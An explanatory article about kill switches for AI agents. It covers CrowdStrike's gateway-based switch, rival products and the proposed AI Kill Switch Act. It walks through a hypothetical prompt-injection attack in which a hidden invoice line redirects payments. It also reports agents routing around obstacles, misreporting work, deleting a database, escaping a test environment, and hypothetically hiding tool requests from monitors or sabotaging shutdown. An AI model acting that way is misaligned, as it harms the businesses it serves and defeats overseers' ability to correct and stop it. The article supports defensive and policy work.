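# Company kill switches for AI agents and government kill switches for AI models

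## How AI agents run, and the points where one can be stopped

On July 23, 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep a means of shutting them down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. On November 3, the security company CrowdStrike launched an "AI Kill Switch", which lets a company cut off the AI agents in its own systems from the AI models they depend on.

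An AI agent is a program that carries out a series of actions, such as running commands or sending messages, and uses a trained AI model to decide each next step. The model usually runs on a provider's servers rather than on the machine where the agent works. CrowdStrike's product is an enterprise kill switch, a tool that an organization uses to stop agents in its own systems. The bill would create a government kill switch, a legal power to order a developer to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system, and would require developers to be able to comply.

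### The agent loop

Imagine an accounts clerk whose laptop runs an agent that reads supplier invoices and schedules payments. The agent is an ordinary program. It can open files, search the company's accounting system and fill in the payment form on the bank's website, but it relies on a model to decide which of these to do next. The model is a hosted one, which customers reach over the internet. On a Friday afternoon the clerk types an instruction: pay the forty invoices in this folder, provided each one matches an order. Then:

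1. The program assembles a prompt, a block of text that holds the clerk's instruction, some standing instructions from the agent's developer and a list of the tools the program can operate.
2. The program sends the prompt to the provider, where the model computes a reply. Engineers call this computation inference.
3. The reply comes back as text. It contains either a final answer for the clerk or a request to use a tool, in this case to open the first invoice.
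4. The program opens the invoice. The model has no hands on the laptop and can only ask.
5. The program adds the contents of the invoice to the record of the job so far, and sends the whole record to the provider as the next request.

The cycle repeats until the model sends a reply that contains no tool call. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle this way for the company's coding agent, Codex, and Anthropic gives much the same account of its own, Claude Code. According to GitHub's *The agent loop*, which covers the Copilot coding agent, each pass sends the model exactly one request, which includes the full history. By that count, the clerk's single instruction leads to 121 requests to the provider, three for each of the forty invoices (to open it, find the matching order and schedule the payment) and one for the closing message.

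The loop runs on the user's side. Anthropic's kit for building agents, for example, runs it in the developer's process and sends only the requests to the provider. The program can also switch models. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes that Codex can work with any model that has a compatible interface. Since the program holds the record of the job, a second model could take over the clerk's invoices halfway through.

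Suppose a thief has hidden a line of text in invoice 18 that gives new bank details for that payment and all later ones, and the model treats the line as an instruction. Security engineers call this prompt injection. By the time the company's security team notices, the agent has scheduled twenty payments, three of them to the thief, and the bank will send all twenty on Monday morning. Someone could stop the agent at five points: the program on the laptop, its credentials and network access, the AI gateway, the provider's service, and the machines that hold the model's weights.

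### The program on the device

The laptop is an endpoint, the security industry's term for a laptop, desktop, server or other device that runs programs, including agents. It is also a managed device, because the company has installed its own security software on it. That software includes a sensor, a program that records which programs run on the device and can block or stop them.

The clerk can close the agent herself, and the security team can close it remotely through the sensor. The team can also block agents in advance. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026) describes a control that lets administrators list the agents allowed to run on managed devices and blocks the rest. Without such a block, a closed agent will run again the next time the clerk opens it.

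Ending the program stops the loop at once, even halfway through a form. The twenty payments are already in the bank's systems, so somebody has to cancel the three bad ones separately, wherever the agent is stopped. Any separate program the agent started on the laptop also keeps running. If it had created a timed job to check the invoice folder every hour, that job would continue. The same agent on a colleague's laptop also keeps running, as does the model.

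The clerk's agent executes its actions on the laptop, but its model reasons on the provider's servers, so the agent can be stopped at places other than the endpoint. CrowdStrike (2026) is therefore only partly right, for this agent, in calling the endpoint the place where agents "reason, plan, and execute".

It is also possible to block individual steps on the device without stopping the whole agent. Some agents have hooks, places in the loop where another program can inspect a step and refuse it. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Guardian*, the product that contains the kill switch, uses hooks in several coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. With a hook in the clerk's agent, the team could refuse every use of the payment form and let the agent keep reading invoices.

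### Credentials and network access

To schedule a payment, the agent has to log in to the bank, probably as the clerk. CrowdStrike said when it introduced Falcon Guardian in September 2026 that agents often run with the full permissions of the users they serve. Administrators at the clerk's company can block the agent's login to the company's systems, and the bank can block its login to the bank's website. But if the agent and the clerk share a login, blocking it also locks out the clerk. One remedy is to give each agent its own identity, with access that lasts only as long as the task. SiliconANGLE reports that CrowdStrike sells a service that does this.

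Without its credentials, the agent can no longer schedule payments, but the loop keeps running. The program receives a refusal from the bank, adds it to the record and sends the record to the model, which may propose another way to get the job done. If the clerk's email still works, the agent could use it to ask the bank to make the payment manually. A session the agent opened before losing its credentials may also last until it expires, depending on how the bank built its website.

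Cutting the laptop's network connection is blunter, because the clerk loses her connection too. The agent can no longer reach the bank or the hosted model, so the loop stalls at its next request. The program and its record of the job stay on the laptop, and depending on its design, the program may resume when somebody reconnects the machine.

### The AI gateway

An AI gateway is a checkpoint between an organization's agents and the AI models they use. The organization routes the agents' requests through the gateway, which can block them. It usually buys the gateway software but decides for itself which requests to let through. Vendors include CrowdStrike, as well as Databricks, Kong and Microsoft, which CrowdStrike named as partners in June 2026.

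CrowdStrike's kill switch acts at this point. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) describes it as blocking an agent's route to its models while leaving the provider running. In the clerk's case, the reply to request 60 contains the instruction to schedule payment 20. If the team blocks the model just after that reply arrives, the program still schedules the payment, but request 61, which would have led the program to open invoice 21, fails.

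The program's next step depends on how the developer wrote it. It may show the clerk an error, wait and try again, or send the same record to a different model that the gateway still allows. It keeps its logins and its access to the files on the laptop, though without a model, nothing directs how it uses them. The block works only if the request goes through the gateway. A company has to set up its agents to use one and, to be sure they do, close the direct route to the provider. Many companies have more than one gateway, and a block at one doesn't apply at the others unless someone adds it there too.

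### The provider's service

To the provider, the clerk's agent is a series of requests from a customer's account. The provider can answer those requests, answer them more slowly or refuse them, and it can do the same for every other customer. It has no control over the clerk's laptop and cannot cancel a payment at her bank.

The bill lists separately several measures that people tend to lump together as "shutting down AI". A developer might suspend a single account or user, end all users' access, or stop inference altogether. It might also disable one capability. If the provider switched off the model's ability to request tools, for example, the clerk could still ask it to explain an invoice, but her agent could not act on the answer. The developer might instead move customers to an earlier version of the model, or throttle the model, which means reducing how much it can do, or how fast,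 without stopping it.

Throttling an agent can give a person time to read what it is doing. When the team notices the fraud, the agent still has 61 requests to make. If each reply takes three seconds and the actions on the laptop take almost no time, the agent will finish in about three minutes. If the provider limits the account to one reply a minute, the same work will take about an hour.

When the provider refuses the account, the program on the laptop stays open and the credentials stay valid, but the next step never arrives, much as when the gateway refused. Rerouting the request around the company's gateway no longer helps, because the provider itself is now refusing it. A request to another provider's model would still get an answer. A request to the same model through a different seller might too, since some developers also license their models to cloud companies that serve them to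 their own customers.

### The machines that hold the weights

A trained model is a very large set of numbers called its weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The provider's service gives users access to machines that hold copies of the weights. These machines may belong to the provider or to a cloud company that rents them out, and their owner can switch them off or erase the weights from them.

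Switching off one machine would probably not affect the clerk's agent. A provider with many customers runs the model on many servers, and when one drops out, the others take over its requests. Powerful AI systems run across multiple computers, so "There's no single plug to pull," as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) put it. To stop the model in this case, the owners have to stop every machine that runs a copy. They can do this without deleting the model. Under the bill, a developer that receives a shutdown order would have to preserve the weights and the records of what the system did.

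Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can run such an open-weight model without its developer. Suppose the clerk's company had downloaded one and installed it on a server in its own office. The agent would work through the same loop, but its requests would go to that server, and no outside provider could refuse them. The company would own both the server and the laptop and could turn both off. The developer could not turn off either machine or do anything about the copies that other people had downloaded. A small enough model can even run on the laptop itself, and the agent then needs a network connection to reach the bank but not to decide its next step. CrowdStrike lists language models among the AI software that developers install on their own machines.

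### One agent, one company or everywhere

The five points differ in how selective a stop can be. Each has a smallest and a largest thing that someone can turn off.

| Where the cut falls | Narrowest stop | Widest stop |
|---|---|---|
| Program on the device | The clerk's agent | That agent on every managed device in the company |
| Credentials and network access | The clerk's agent, if it has its own identity | Every login and connection the company controls |
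| AI gateway | One agent, if the gateway can tell agents apart | Every AI request that passes through the gateway |
| Provider's service | One user or account | Every customer of the service |
| Machines that hold the weights | One server | Every copy on machines the owner controls |

Stopping a single agent causes the least disruption. In July 2026, the security company JetStream advertised a switch that halts one compromised agent in seconds and leaves the customer's other AI systems running. At the clerk's company, the invoices would wait while everyone else kept working.

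Blocking a model throughout one company affects more people, but no one outside that company. With CrowdStrike's switch, as launched, the security team selects models and providers, and the gateway then refuses requests to them. CrowdStrike lists a version that can select types of agent as "coming soon". If the clerk's colleagues in sales use the same model to draft quotes, they lose access at the same moment, although their agents caused no problem.

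Whoever runs a model can stop it everywhere, as can a government with the power to compel them. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), the US Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Such a stop would end the clerk's trouble with invoice 21, but it would also take the model away from every other customer, including any hospital or power company that had built it into its daily work.

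## CrowdStrike's case: companies should be able to stop their own agents

If the clerk's company didn't have its own switch, its security team might have to ask the AI provider to stop her agent, and wait. CrowdStrike argues that the company should hold the switch. The company gave the agent its access, and AJ Shipley, CrowdStrike's chief product officer, told SiliconANGLE in September 2026 that the company, as the customer, is accountable for the results.

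### Why a written policy may not be enough

An agent on a work laptop can often do whatever its user can. CrowdStrike warns that agents are gaining system-level privilege, which lets them read files, start other programs and use saved logins. They can combine these actions across the laptop, the company's cloud servers and its software-as-a-service (SaaS) applications, which run on vendors' servers and are used over the internet. According to EconoTimes, CrowdStrike worries that an agent with this much access can go beyond what its user authorized. Such actions are also hard to detect. When a clerk's agent submits a payment, the bank receives the clerk's own login from the clerk's laptop. CrowdStrike calls such behavior "indistinguishable from legitimate user activity".

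Companies can write rules for their agents, but when CrowdStrike introduced Falcon Guardian, its founder and chief executive, George Kurtz, said that "governance alone can't stop an agent already in motion". The forty invoices are an example, because the clerk told her agent to pay any invoice that matched an order. Invoice 18 matched one, and the thief had changed only the bank details, so the payments to the thief broke no written rule.

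Kurtz's point is strongest against written rules that no system enforces. If the bank's website had required a second person to approve new bank details, the fraud would have failed at invoice 18 without a kill switch. Shipley came close to conceding this when he briefed reporters before CrowdStrike's November conference in Barcelona. According to *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe* (Alspach, 2026), he said that attackers who use AI rely on old techniques at new speed and scale, and that the weaknesses they exploit are "all preventable gaps". Most companies will still have some gaps they failed to close, and a kill switch is meant for those.

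An agent can also go wrong without any attacker. Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) quotes a CrowdStrike statement that calls agents "goal-seeking" and says they look for another path when they meet an obstacle. An agent with valid logins and approved tools may still ignore an instruction or report work it never did.

Shipley's example was an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He told SiliconANGLE that Guardian offers a real-time view of a swarm like that one, which he put at 1,000 to 1,400 agents. He also said that CrowdStrike's service for giving each agent its own identity could keep the agents from pooling their access. These are a vendor's claims about products that were not tested in the incident, and they hold only if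 someone had installed the products in the right place beforehand.

Kurtz rejects slowing AI down as a response to such risks. "Slowing down future AI development won't fix the risks in front of us," he told the Barcelona audience, adding that powerful models are already everywhere and that attackers have them too. This is hard to dispute for existing models, since a pause on next year's models would leave this year's running. But many people who want to slow development fear models that nobody has built yet, and Kurtz's remark doesn't address that fear. A company's kill switch is meant for the agents it deploys itself, and it can't stop a model that an attacker runs on the attacker's own machines. To counter attackers, Kurtz proposes giving defenders more capable AI.

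CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the kill switch. It says its software already runs on hundreds of millions of devices, and that this "structural advantage" now defines the security of agents.

### From finding an agent to switching it off

Falcon Guardian, which contains the kill switch, grew out of an earlier product, Falcon AI Detection and Response. According to NAND Research's *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian*, the first version of that product monitored how employees used AI and blocked attacks in prompts. Guardian extends this to agents that run on the device, using the sensor CrowdStrike's customers already have.

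A security team can't stop an agent it doesn't know about, so Guardian starts with an inventory. The sensor looks for agents on each managed device, including "shadow" agents that employees installed without approval. It lists who deployed each agent, whether it is running or dormant, and its security status. The inventory covers Windows and macOS according to CrowdStrike's September 1 press release, but a company blog post from the same day adds Linux. The difference matters to companies that run agents on servers, because many servers run Linux.

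For the agents it supports, Guardian also keeps a record linking each user request to the identity the agent used, the tools it called and what the device then did. An analyst who noticed an odd payment could trace it from the clerk's laptop back to her Friday instruction, and possibly to the line hidden in invoice 18. The analyst could then check whether other agents had opened the same file. Security teams call the extent of the damage the blast radius, and here it might include every colleague whose agent had read an invoice from the same thief.

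Someone or something still has to notice that the payment is odd. Guardian looks for attacks on agents, such as prompt injection, and for malicious behavior by the agents themselves. Shipley said the hardest case is an agent that behaves abnormally without breaking a rule, because tools that search for violations find none. On November 4, CrowdStrike announced another feature for such cases, Agent Insider Threat Detection, which learns how each agent and the person behind it normally behave and raises an alert when the agent departs from that pattern. The clerk's agent might trigger an alert by paying three suppliers in a row through one unfamiliar account. But if she had installed the agent that morning, the feature would have little or no record of its normal behavior for comparison.

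Radauskas (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike AI Kill Switch targets rogue AI agents* that experts think detection must come first. The switch's design supports this view, because it does nothing until a person decides to use it. "A human makes that decision," Shipley told reporters, and CrowdStrike reserves the decision for an authorized administrator. Some of Guardian's other defenses are automatic, including the containment described in the September blog post, which blocks malicious agent behavior and compromised machines. This difference makes sense because a mistaken block on one step does little harm, while a mistaken shutdown could hold up all of a company's payments.

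Customers can also pay CrowdStrike's analysts to watch their agents around the clock through a service called Falcon Complete. Customers who use it should decide in advance whether the analysts may use the kill switch at night without first contacting someone on the customer's staff.

Once the administrator triggers the switch, Guardian instructs the connected AI gateways to refuse the agent's requests to its models. *CrowdStrike представила інструмент AI Kill Switch для блокування автономних AI-агентів* (2026), from the Ukrainian trade publication Компьютерное Обозрение, compares this to a circuit breaker. The gateway may be CrowdStrike's own, which comes with Guardian at no separate charge, or another vendor's. In June, months before it launched the kill switch, CrowdStrike announced connections between its platform and gateways including Google Cloud, LiteLLM and TrueFoundry. Those connections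 were for purposes such as threat detection and access control, so a customer with one of these gateways would do well to test that a kill command gets through.

Guardian records each use of the switch in an audit trail of administrators' actions, which is separate from the record of the agent's actions. If the clerk's colleagues in sales lost access to their model for an afternoon, the company could find out later who had cut it off.

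People also decide when to restart an agent. Shipley spoke of customers shutting down AI "until they decide it's safe for it to run again". The program on the clerk's laptop still holds the record of her agent's job, including the thief's line from invoice 18. If the team only lifted the block, the program might send the same record to the model and keep paying the thief. Before the clerk could safely restart the agent on the remaining invoices, the team would have to close that session, remove the thief's invoice from the folder and cancel the three bad payments.

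### One agent, or all AI

Shipley described two uses of the switch. A person can act "with surgical precision" against a particular agent, or pull "the circuit breaker" and shut down all AI in the company. He presented the first as the normal use and the second as possible "if necessary".

In the invoice fraud, if the team knows that only the clerk's agent read invoice 18, it should stop only that agent. But the thief may have sent similar invoices to twenty other employees, and it could take hours to find out whose agents had opened them. The team might then prefer to stop every agent before investigating, even though this would halt a lot of harmless work.

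To stop only the intended agent, the gateway must be able to tell agents apart. CrowdStrike designed it to use data from the rest of its platform, including the user, device and agent behind a request. In principle, that is enough to distinguish the clerk's agent from the sales team's. At launch, however, administrators selected models and providers rather than agents. Even the planned selection by type of agent would be less precise than Shipley's description suggests, because the clerk and her colleagues in accounts may all use the same type.

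### What was available on November 3

Press coverage of the launch ran together several controls that were at different stages. The table sorts them by where they act.

| Control | Where it acts | Status when CrowdStrike launched the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking types of agent that the company has not approved | Managed devices | Part of Falcon Guardian since September |
| Cutting an agent off from its models | A connected AI gateway | Live |
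| Ending an agent that is already running | Managed devices | Promised "soon", without a date |
| Coordinated containment elsewhere | Identities, cloud servers, SaaS applications and browsers | In development |

The last three rows are based on EconoTimes's report, the clearest account published on launch day. CrowdStrike (2026) described the switch similarly in its launch blog post, as "quick control over AI model access" and a foundation for coordinated containment across its platform.

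Other accounts described the switch as already working. HWSW's *Ügynök-likvidátort rakott a Falcon Guardianbe a CrowdStrike* (2026), a Hungarian report, said it could already stop an agent from executing, prevent it from restarting and remove its network access. Компьютерное Обозрение also presented these as working features, and the technology site CSO Online, quoted by Slashdot, wrote that the switch "lets security teams terminate an AI agent".

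CrowdStrike probably caused the confusion by mixing present and future tense. In the launch statement that Slashdot reproduces, it wrote that a defender "can terminate" an agent where it runs, but that the switch "will give" the decision-maker that control. On its conference page, CrowdStrike (2026) used the present tense to advertise the power to "terminate rogue agents at the root".

EconoTimes' version is more likely to be correct because it separates what was live from what was planned and fits the description on CrowdStrike's blog. CrowdStrike does not appear to have announced by early December that endpoint termination had shipped.

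Part of the disagreement has a simpler explanation. Компьютерное Обозрение writes that the switch uses Guardian's policies to keep an agent from restarting, and Guardian has had one such policy, its list of approved agents, since September. SiliconANGLE's coverage of the September launch named only the gateway and the managed service as not yet shipping. So the clerk's company could have taken her agent's type off the list in September, though that would also have blocked the same agent on every colleague's laptop.

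The sensor can already stop a program on a device. To stop an agent completely, it would also have to find whatever the agent had started, such as the hourly job that checks the clerk's invoice folder. Guardian's record of which action led to which should help. The need for this search seems a plausible reason why termination came later than the gateway block, but CrowdStrike hasn't explained the timing.

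CrowdStrike released its kill switch first at the gateway, which fits poorly with its own argument. In September the company had called the endpoint "the only enforcement point with complete execution visibility" and criticized rules that can't stop an agent in motion. With the switch it launched two months later, an agent that has just received an instruction can still carry it out. CrowdStrike had moved quickly, though. In early September its gateway was not yet in beta testing, and Shipley said the company did not have a kill switch for rogue agents, at least in the form customers might expect. By November 3 the gateway was generally available and the first version of the switch was running on it.

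The planned controls would draw on products that CrowdStrike already sells or has announced. According to Компьютерное Обозрение, its identity product would revoke an agent's permissions, Falcon Shield would act in SaaS applications, and its enterprise browser would end sessions on websites. Ending sessions would matter to the clerk, whose agent uses the bank's website and might still be logged in after losing access to its model.

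Some of this is already possible without the kill switch. CrowdStrike describes an identity service that revokes an agent's access when it detects the agent misusing its permissions. The kill switch would let an administrator cut off the agent in all these places with one decision. Until it exists, a security team has to make each cut separately and may miss one.

CrowdStrike also announced in Barcelona that it was building Guardian's protection into Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The integration is meant to secure Cowork's agents throughout their life, with the same controls a customer uses for its other agents. If the clerk used Cowork for her invoices, Guardian could watch the agent from inside the application as well as from the laptop's operating system. In its short description of the integration, CrowdStrike promises protection in general terms and doesn't list a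 kill switch for Cowork.

### Testing agents before they run, and explaining them afterward

Alongside the kill switch, CrowdStrike announced that it had agreed to buy two companies, Fiddler AI and Dreadnode. It did not disclose the terms, but Alspach cites *The Wall Street Journal* for prices of about $400 million and $95 million. Fiddler's technology will become a product called Falcon Observe, which Kurtz compared to a flight recorder. It should explain what an agent did and why, and detect when an agent drifts from its intended behavior. Dreadnode's software is for testing before a company puts an agent to use. It tries more than 100 attack strategies against models, applications and agents, and such a test might have revealed that the clerk's agent would obey a line of text hidden in an invoice. CrowdStrike expected both deals to close by January 31, 2027, so neither technology was part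 of the product at launch.

### Rival kill switches

CrowdStrike was not the first company to sell a kill switch for AI agents. *The Agentic Kill Switch* (Shah, 2026) introduced one from the security company Straiker on August 4 and called it the industry's first, although JetStream had advertised its own in July. Straiker makes much the same case as CrowdStrike. Its chief executive, Ankur Shah, told SecurityBrief US that "'open a ticket' is not an incident response plan" for software that keeps working outside business hours.

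These products shut off different things. With Straiker's switch, a person chooses an agent that is compromised, misbehaving or high-risk and takes it offline within seconds. The first version of CrowdStrike's switch removes the agent's model but leaves the agent running. In the clerk example, an agent that had lost only its model could still finish scheduling payment 20, which an agent that was truly offline could not do.

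JetStream, which is both a partner and a competitor of CrowdStrike, also promises to stop a single agent. CrowdStrike lists JetStream among the gateway products that connect to its platform, so a company could send its agents' requests through JetStream and still apply CrowdStrike's rules to them. Forkast puts both companies, along with a registry from Amazon's cloud business, in what it calls the authorization and enforcement layer of agent security. That category is too broad for a buyer, because a product that enforces rules at a gateway can miss an agent that a product on the laptop would catch.

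HWSW reported in September that the chip company Nvidia wanted to build a firewall around agents. The project is linked to Nvidia's BlueField processors, which handle a server's network traffic separately from the main processor. A firewall would stop an agent from reaching other systems but would not end the program or remove files the agent had already copied. An agent would find it harder to tamper with the firewall than with CrowdStrike's sensor, because the firewall would run on a separate processor. The sensor runs on the same machine as the agent it watches, and an agent with system-level privilege might try to disable it.

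## The case for a national kill switch: the AI Kill Switch Act

A company that buys a kill switch for AI agents can stop only the agents in its own systems. If the model itself is faulty, the same problem may appear at thousands of customers at once, and each would have to notice it and use its own switch. The model's provider could stop it for all of them. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require the largest providers to keep that ability and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it.

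### Why the sponsors want the government to have a say

The bill's sponsors, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want to guard against developers being unable or unwilling to stop their own systems. A developer might be unable to because, according to Lieu's office, nothing currently requires developers to keep a working means of intervening. A developer might be unwilling to because shutting down a popular model costs it income from every customer, while much of the harm from leaving the model on may fall on people who never bought it.

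The bill would require developers to be able to shut down their models, and it would let the government order a shutdown when a developer is unwilling. The Secretary would issue the order and the developer's engineers would carry it out, so the developer would still operate the switch but would no longer have the final say over when to use it.

Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, makes the longest case for the bill. He argues that agents can be dangerous without malice, because they keep looking for a way to finish a task after a person would have given up. One of his examples is an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April, then explained that it had been trying to fix a mismatch in login details. That accident hurt one company, so it supports giving customers a kill switch more than it supports giving the federal government one.

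Lieu's other main example, the Commerce Department's export directive of June 12 against two Anthropic models, supports the bill better. He argues that officials had to improvise with a trade law that offered no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown, while others conclude from the directive that the government already has the tools it needs. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," Lieu writes. The details support him. The directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

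Lieu also compares the power to a product recall. Regulators already order contaminated food off the shelves and unsafe cars in for repair. A hosted model is easier to recall than a toy because nobody has to find the buyers. But recalling the model could be more disruptive, because a hospital might depend on it.

Lieu and Moran cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is evidence that voters support the duty on developers, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they want a Homeland Security secretary to decide when a developer must shut a model down.

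### Covered developers and covered systems

The bill defines a "covered entity", which its sponsors call a "covered developer" in their press release, as a company that meets three conditions. It must operate a covered system, or a system that incorporates one. It must offer that technology to others, for example as a hosted service. And, together with its affiliates, it must have had at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. A company is exempt if it operates or offers such a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

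A covered system ("covered technology" in the bill) is an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power at the going US cloud price. For example, a system that took 40 million hours of chip time would be covered at $3 an hour, but would fall below the threshold if the price dropped to $2, because the computing would then be worth $80 million instead of $120 million. The U.S. House text doesn't specify which date's price to use, so falling prices might move an existing model out of coverage.

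A larger ambiguity in the revenue test is whether the revenue must come from the particular model in question. If it must, a developer that releases a new model in June 2027 would have no 2026 revenue from it, and the model would not bring the developer under the law until 2028, even if it went wrong in September 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) summarizes the test in roughly this way. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the bill as applying to companies that earn $500 million a year from such technology, which would let income from older models count. The sponsors probably intend the broader reading, since the newest models worry them most.

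The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, could settle both points. Within 90 days of enactment, and every year after, it would have to update the definitions of covered entity and covered technology. Among other things, it would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the potential of these companies' work to advance AI capabilities in cybersecurity or in chemical, biological and nuclear matters, and how developers make their models' weights available. However, Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, according to CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

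### "Catastrophic harm" and the trigger for an order

The press release describes the bill as a response to AI systems that can cause "catastrophic harm". The phrase does not appear anywhere in the bill, so it has no legal definition there. The Secretary's power depends instead on a "covered incident", which can be any of the following:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a covered system down, or interference with one
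- conduct by the system that a developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the item on deaths and damage requires a minimum amount of harm. The bill gives examples of loss of control, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or obtains its own weights without permission, but the general definition is much wider. When the model behind the clerk's agent acted on the line hidden in invoice 18, it pursued the thief's goal. If that model is large enough to be covered, the three fraudulent payments might count as a loss-of-control scenario, which the provider would have to report to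 the Secretary within 15 days of learning of it. Prompt injection is common, so a strict reading could flood the department with reports. Roll Call reports that CISA would decide which incidents are covered, but the bill's text requires it to update only the definitions of the companies and the technology.

In another way, the trigger is narrower than the sponsors suggest. The bill requires the Secretary to determine first that a covered incident "has occurred", while Lieu writes that the Secretary could act against a model that "poses a catastrophic risk". The Secretary need not wait for deaths, since a model that hid a capability from its monitors would already have caused an incident. But a model that criminals could use to attack a power grid, and have not yet used, might fit none of the four descriptions of a covered incident.

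That gap affects the events the sponsors cite. They say the bill addresses the problems behind the June directive and the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Before the directive, the government had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards of one Anthropic model. People could exploit that weakness, but it was not obviously something the model itself had done.

The bill might not cover the OpenAI incident for a different reason, which Broadband Breakfast points out. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and this one began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Lieu could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that a model that has escaped onto the internet is no longer in one. But the bill doesn't define "structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that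 the incident still falls under that exception.

The dates may explain the poor fit. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, but the draft is time-stamped July 13, eight days before the disclosure.

### What developers would have to be able to do

CISA would have 90 days after enactment to issue a rule requiring covered companies to maintain the ability to stop inference, shut the system down, cut off users' access, and suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use. The bill doesn't specify how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference.

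Throttling is missing from this list, although the press release says that developers would have to be able to do it. It appears in a separate list, along with disabling a capability and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. CISA must consider requiring these measures but could decide not to. A Secretary might then want to slow a model down in an emergency and find that its developer had never built a way to do so. Lieu describes the response as "graduated by design: restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The bill requires an order to be proportionate to the incident, but doesn't require the Secretary to try milder measures first.

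While writing the rule, CISA would also have to consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill doesn't repeat that requirement for when the Secretary issues an order, although the risk to a hospital, for example, would be most immediate then.

The bill does not require developers to test the switch. A developer could write a shutdown procedure, file it and never try it, then discover in an emergency that servers in one region kept answering requests. CISA would verify a shutdown after an order, for example by audit or on-site inspection. The agency could recommend earlier tests in the voluntary shutdown standards it would have to publish, but those are due 180 days after enactment, three months later than the binding rule they might help developers follow.

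A clause meant to forgive small mistakes makes this omission worse. A violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for a faulty reporting form, but read literally, the clause would also excuse a developer whose untested switch failed during an emergency, as long as the developer repaired it by that deadline.

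### Orders and penalties

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Neither could veto the order, and the Secretary would not need a judge's approval.

A company that disobeyed an order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day. For other violations, such as failing to maintain a shutdown capability or to report an incident, the limit is $2 million a day. A company that just met the revenue test could lose a full year's revenue, $500 million, after disobeying an order for 25 days. But a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day and might decide it could afford the penalty. The Secretary could impose penalties only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, which would be too late to affect the first hours of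 an emergency. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order would probably worry a very large company more than the penalty.

### One order, from first report to restored service

Suppose the model behind the clerk's agent is covered, and its provider discovers that the model has been hiding some of its tool requests from the software that monitors it. This concealment is a covered incident, even though nobody has died and no money is missing. The hidden requests all came from agents that make payments. The days in the table below are invented, and the last column shows which steps the bill specifies.

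| Day | Step | Does the bill specify it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The provider discovers the hidden requests | It doesn't require the provider to act at once |
| 9 | The provider reports the incident to the Secretary | Yes, within 15 days of learning of it |
| 10 | The Secretary consults and determines that a covered incident has occurred | Yes, but with no deadline or standard of proof |
| 11 | The Secretary orders the provider to cut off agents that make payments | Yes, if the action is proportionate |
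| 11 | The provider complies, preserves the weights and records, notifies customers and confirms to the Secretary | Yes, with the last three due "as soon as practicable" |
| 12 | CISA begins to verify compliance, and the Secretary reports to Congress | Yes, but with no deadlines |
| 13 | The provider asks the Secretary to reconsider | Yes, within 48 hours of the order, which stays in force |
| 18 | The Secretary's answer is due | Yes, within five days, and no answer counts as a refusal |
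| 40 | The provider says it has fixed the model | No |
| 45 | Someone checks the fix | No |
| 50 | The Secretary lifts the order | No |
| 51 | The provider restores service and tells its customers | No |

On day 11 the clerk's agent loses access to its model, but her colleagues in sales can still use it to draft quotes. The bill allows such a limited suspension because it lists suspending a "use pattern" among the possible actions. Her company should receive a notice of the order and its likely effects, though the provider has to notify customers only "to the extent practicable". If the company thinks the order is a mistake, the bill gives it no way to object. Only the provider can ask for reconsideration or, until day 71, ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The provision on court review doesn't specify whether the order stays in force while the judges consider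 it.

The bill explains in detail how to impose an order but has no provisions for ending one. It sets no maximum duration or review date, and it doesn't say what evidence of a fix would be enough. By day 40, when the provider has something new to show, the 48 hours for reconsideration are long past. The Secretary can presumably withdraw an order, and angry customers would be a reason to do so quickly. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models before the end of June, even though the law it was using had no AI procedure. But under the bill, a provider that restarted the model without permission would risk the $20 million daily penalty even if it had fixed the problem.

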